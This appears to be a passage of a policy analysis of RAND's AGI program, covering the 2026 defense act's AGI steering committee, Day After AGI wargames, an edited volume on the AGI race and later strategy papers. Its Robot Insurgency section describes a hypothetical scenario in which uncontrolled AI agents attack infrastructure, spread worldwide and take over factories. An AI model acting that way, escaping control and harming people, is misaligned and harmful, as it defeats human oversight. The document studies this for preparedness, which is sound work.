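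A revised version became law in December as part of the annual defense authorization act. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The section still mentions AGI several times but no longer defines it. When lawmakers released the compromise text, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a definition from IBM.

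The act required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must meet at least quarterly. Its work includes forecasting the technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and writing a policy for using and governing AI more advanced than any that exists. It must also consider how humans could override such systems. A report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

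Several of these duties match what Mitre asked for, especially the requirement to look ahead. Other parts of the act resemble his advice on testing and experiments. It orders a common framework for assessing AI models and a task force on isolated computing environments where the military can try them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). But the act reserves no seats on the steering committee for AI companies and does not explicitly require a response plan for a loss of control. Harrigan's later proposal comes closer to Mitre's third recommendation.

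None of this shows that Mitre influenced the law. Rounds heard his testimony and then introduced the bill, but the bill does not mention Mitre or RAND, and others wanted the same thing. ARI, an advocacy group, lists the steering committee among its own policy wins.

The White House came closest to providing the regular channel that Mitre found missing. On September 29, 2026, it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force is to carry out the accord with six leading developers. The director of national intelligence may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security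 standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). That would give companies a formal role in setting the rules, whereas Mitre had asked for a way to keep officials informed about the technology.

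## The program's agenda, methods and audience

In the first post of the program's newsletter, Mitre and Predd posed the initiative's central question: "How should the U.S. government respond to the potential emergence of AGI?" They wanted researchers to identify what AGI would let people and states do, work out the consequences for military operations and world politics, and analyze possible policy responses. The initiative brought together philosophers, diplomats, engineers and economists, and Mitre and Predd welcomed disagreement among them. They called the newsletter an experiment, a quicker outlet for hypotheses than RAND's longer studies.

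The center still works on that question, but for a wider audience. According to RAND, it now considers strategies that both "government and private sector decisionmakers" could adopt. Including companies makes sense because they build the most advanced models and officials would need their help in a crisis. One of the center's four areas of work is finding common ground that does not depend on settling what AGI means, which is sensible because critics often attack the term. The others are strategy, planning, and the Day After AGI games, in which participants act as senior officials responding to a crisis caused by advanced AI.

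The games reflect the view that events often overturn a president's priorities. Chorev, then Mitre's deputy, and Predd made this point in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025). George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, and Joe Biden wanted stable relations with Russia until it invaded Ukraine. They argued that in both cases officials could have foreseen many of the underlying trends but did not plan for the worst results. They thought that within the decade AI could similarly force Washington to act.

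In *Infinite Potential*, one of RAND's reports on the games, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expected American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. That may be too pessimistic, since Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its steering committee without waiting for a crisis. But if they are even partly right, officials have good reason to rehearse for such crises.

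### How a Day After AGI game works

RAND adapted the format from an older "Day After" method that its researchers had developed. The first report on the new games, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), came out in October 2025, when Mitre still led the division. It covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

A game lasts two hours, needs no preparation, and has ten to sixteen players. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. In Two Moonshots, a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.

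In the first turn, players receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. An expert briefs them and answers questions before they discuss what to do. In the second turn, they learn that a leading American AI company has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and that it wants direct government support. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different runs. They look for the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the ready-made response plans, or "playbooks", players wished someone had written.

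The players in Two Moonshots first had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement, which required them to judge the technology behind each. They also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give AI companies sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed most about the first-mover advantage. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. This resembles the disagreement between people who expect a wonder weapon and people who expect a systemic shift. The players wanted the government to be able to assess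 quickly whether a lead would last, but the game could not show whether it would.

Within a year of the report, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived, but he offered no test. This was close to part of the second turn. The players' wish for an independent way to judge such claims seems justified.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Smith and colleagues describe four runs of a more violent scenario, Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

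The players found that they could not choose a response until they knew who or what was behind the attack. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to preempt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both, some players looked for measures that would be useful in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attack might have compromised.

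They also wanted a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed for one. Such a plan might require many companies, some of them foreign, to build physical shutdown switches into their products, and players in two runs discussed the consequences for security and civil rights. The discussion adds detail to Mitre's advice to the Senate to prepare for a loss of control, but it is weak evidence that a loss of control is likely, because the designers chose that crisis.

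### What the games can establish

Rich Girven, who helps run the games, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In a newsletter post about the first report, he counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. The center now says it has run the games hundreds of times.

The games are good at revealing what officials don't know. If experienced officials in several separate groups all ask who can shut down a power system, and nobody knows, the government has a specific question to answer. The games are much less useful for choosing between policies. The designers write the scenario in advance and every player is on the American side, so a game cannot show how Beijing would react to an American decision. Two hours of talk also cannot reproduce the pressure of a real emergency or the weeks of argument between agencies that might follow.

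By RAND's figures, the four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single current or former official among its 12 players. RAND recruited partly through recommendations and by looking for people interested in AI policy, so many of the "participants" who call for more government capacity to analyze AI already study the subject. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they would need to run a scenario many more times to judge which policies are best.

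### The volume on the AGI race

Mitre edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* with Horowitz, Predd, Emma Borden and Natalia Henry, and the five signed its introduction. RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, released the volume on September 24, 2025. The editors let each contributor define "AGI" and "the race." According to a footnote in the volume, Mitre and Colin Kahl had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that July that the United States and China were running five different races.

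The volume's contributors disagree most clearly over the speed of AGI development. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbors into arming too. The dilemma is worse when states cannot see each other's capabilities, and AI capabilities cannot be counted the way missiles can. Kreps concludes that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. She also expects AGI to help leaders simulate crises and foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

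Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees speed itself as the danger. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers often had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He accepts that more mature safety procedures explain part of the change, but argues that companies were still releasing models with faults they could easily have found. He expects the same habits to do more damage once armed forces depend on AI.

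Kreps's argument depends on rivals disclosing a lot, including test results and how much computing power they use. She concedes that a state that discloses this while its rival does not may end up worse off. The editors ask whether a race would make such openness less likely. It probably would, since a government that believes it is about to win has a strong reason to stay secretive.

The two contributors also gave very different timelines. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Shortening the uncertain period would be valuable if it could last decades, but if AGI is two years away, there is little left to shorten and much less time to make it safe. Progress in 2026 makes Brundage's timeline look more realistic than Kreps's, which weakens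 her case for going faster.

Other chapters cover what states might do with AGI and what they fear others will do with it. Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence will survive because an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect systems from networks. He worries more about small groups that might use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction or to turn a society against itself. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that false beliefs can still start wars, since a government might attack a rival's AI program because it wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

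Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control would fail because civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example through watermarks or special hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The editors call the idea "powerful and novel". One weakness is that a military that wanted to surprise its enemies would have good reason to leave its software unmarked.

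### The 2026 strategy papers

Mitre stopped leading the division in January 2026. He was not an author on the March paper on common ground, the April paper on the AGI Rideout strategy or the November report on economic games.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to move past the dispute between people who want faster AI and people who fear it. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, each of which depends on the other: a way of living with AI systems that leaves humans with real control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop that way of living. Yuan (2026), a research assistant at a Fudan University center, introduced a Chinese translation of the paper and highlighted its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid a future in which they can no longer determine their own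 course.

The Rideout strategy, published in April, grew out of a similar concern with stability. In the 2025 volume, Mueller had listed ways to prevent an attack on a country's AGI program. A state could make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival reasons to hold back, such as shared technology. He and David Frelinger then developed the first approach into a strategy. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. To that end, they propose a more resilient AI industry and defenses against rivals' AI-enabled forces.

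By September, RAND was writing about superintelligence. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarized its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which aims to keep American options open because so much about the technology is unknown. The strategy calls for investing in coexistence with AI and in tools to monitor AI systems and verify agreements. These two parts closely resemble the two requirements in the March paper. The strategy also calls for overhauling national security institutions and helping citizens, companies and officials respond to AI, including through emergency plans.

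RAND compared seven broader strategies that the United States might eventually need. In one, it leads AI development and suppresses everyone else's. In another, it develops safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China. A third is a verified global halt to development above certain thresholds. The bleakest, for use if prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible, is to build self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI. The right choice depends on five unknowns, including how close the danger is and whether any country can gain a decisive lead. Acting alone might make sense if the United States could gain and keep such a lead, and other strategies become possible if states can cooperate on restraint.

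Some options undermine others, so it is hard to keep them all open, though doing so is attractive when so little is certain. Years spent suppressing Chinese AI, for example, would make Beijing less willing to join a halt or a shared project. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the United States must spend a lot of money to keep its choices. He thinks the country is now mostly pursuing acceleration, and compares this to improving a car's engine without adding seatbelts or brakes.

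The November report covers areas that Mitre's five problems barely touch. Sytsma (2026) and three colleagues reviewed 26 games about economic disruption and its effects on business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The players were responding to scenarios about severe disruption, so their warnings show what worried them but can't be used to forecast unemployment. The games ran from April 2025 to May 2026, so the work began under Mitre, though the report came out after he left.

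Mitre has also contributed to colleagues' work that he did not co-author. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains the mathematical model of the AGI race, thanks him in its acknowledgments.

### Audiences in government and beyond

Mitre addressed Congress in his Senate testimony and defense staff in his SMA talk. In May 2025 he, Predd and two RAND colleagues discussed the five problems at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and that November he and Predd gave their public webinar. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting on AGI and global risk that included RAND experts and Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats. Participants broadly agreed that the dangers do not depend on a single technological milestone, a view similar to the center's.

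The games have brought in more working officials. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited people from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. Former officials, including deputy secretaries, also took part. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The 119 participants included senior government officials. The economic games included representatives of business and civil society.

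The center says its games are also meant to prepare international partners. For European audiences, RAND has a separate branch, RAND Europe, whose experts and partners discussed the continent's readiness in the February 2026 webinar *Is Europe Prepared for AGI?* These events show that the program's ideas have reached people with power, but attendance lists don't establish whether anyone changed a decision as a result.

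### Donors and independence

RAND's 2025 volume and its Robot Insurgency report list the same eight sources that made or recommended philanthropic gifts: Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and Ergo Impact. The November 2026 report instead credits "RAND's own resources", which include operating income, unrestricted gifts and payments from an investment fund.

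RAND says that donors do not influence its findings. To support this, it publishes its sources of funding, requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and sends research reports to peer reviewers. These safeguards protect a study's conclusions better than its choice of subject. A donor worried about catastrophic AI can pay for more research on it without influencing the findings, and officials may then hear more about that danger than about others.

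The program has published views that such a donor might dislike. Kreps argued for a faster route to AGI, and Fearon argued that a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power would remain infeasible. But both are outside scholars, so their chapters are weak evidence of how free RAND's own staff feel to disagree with their funders.
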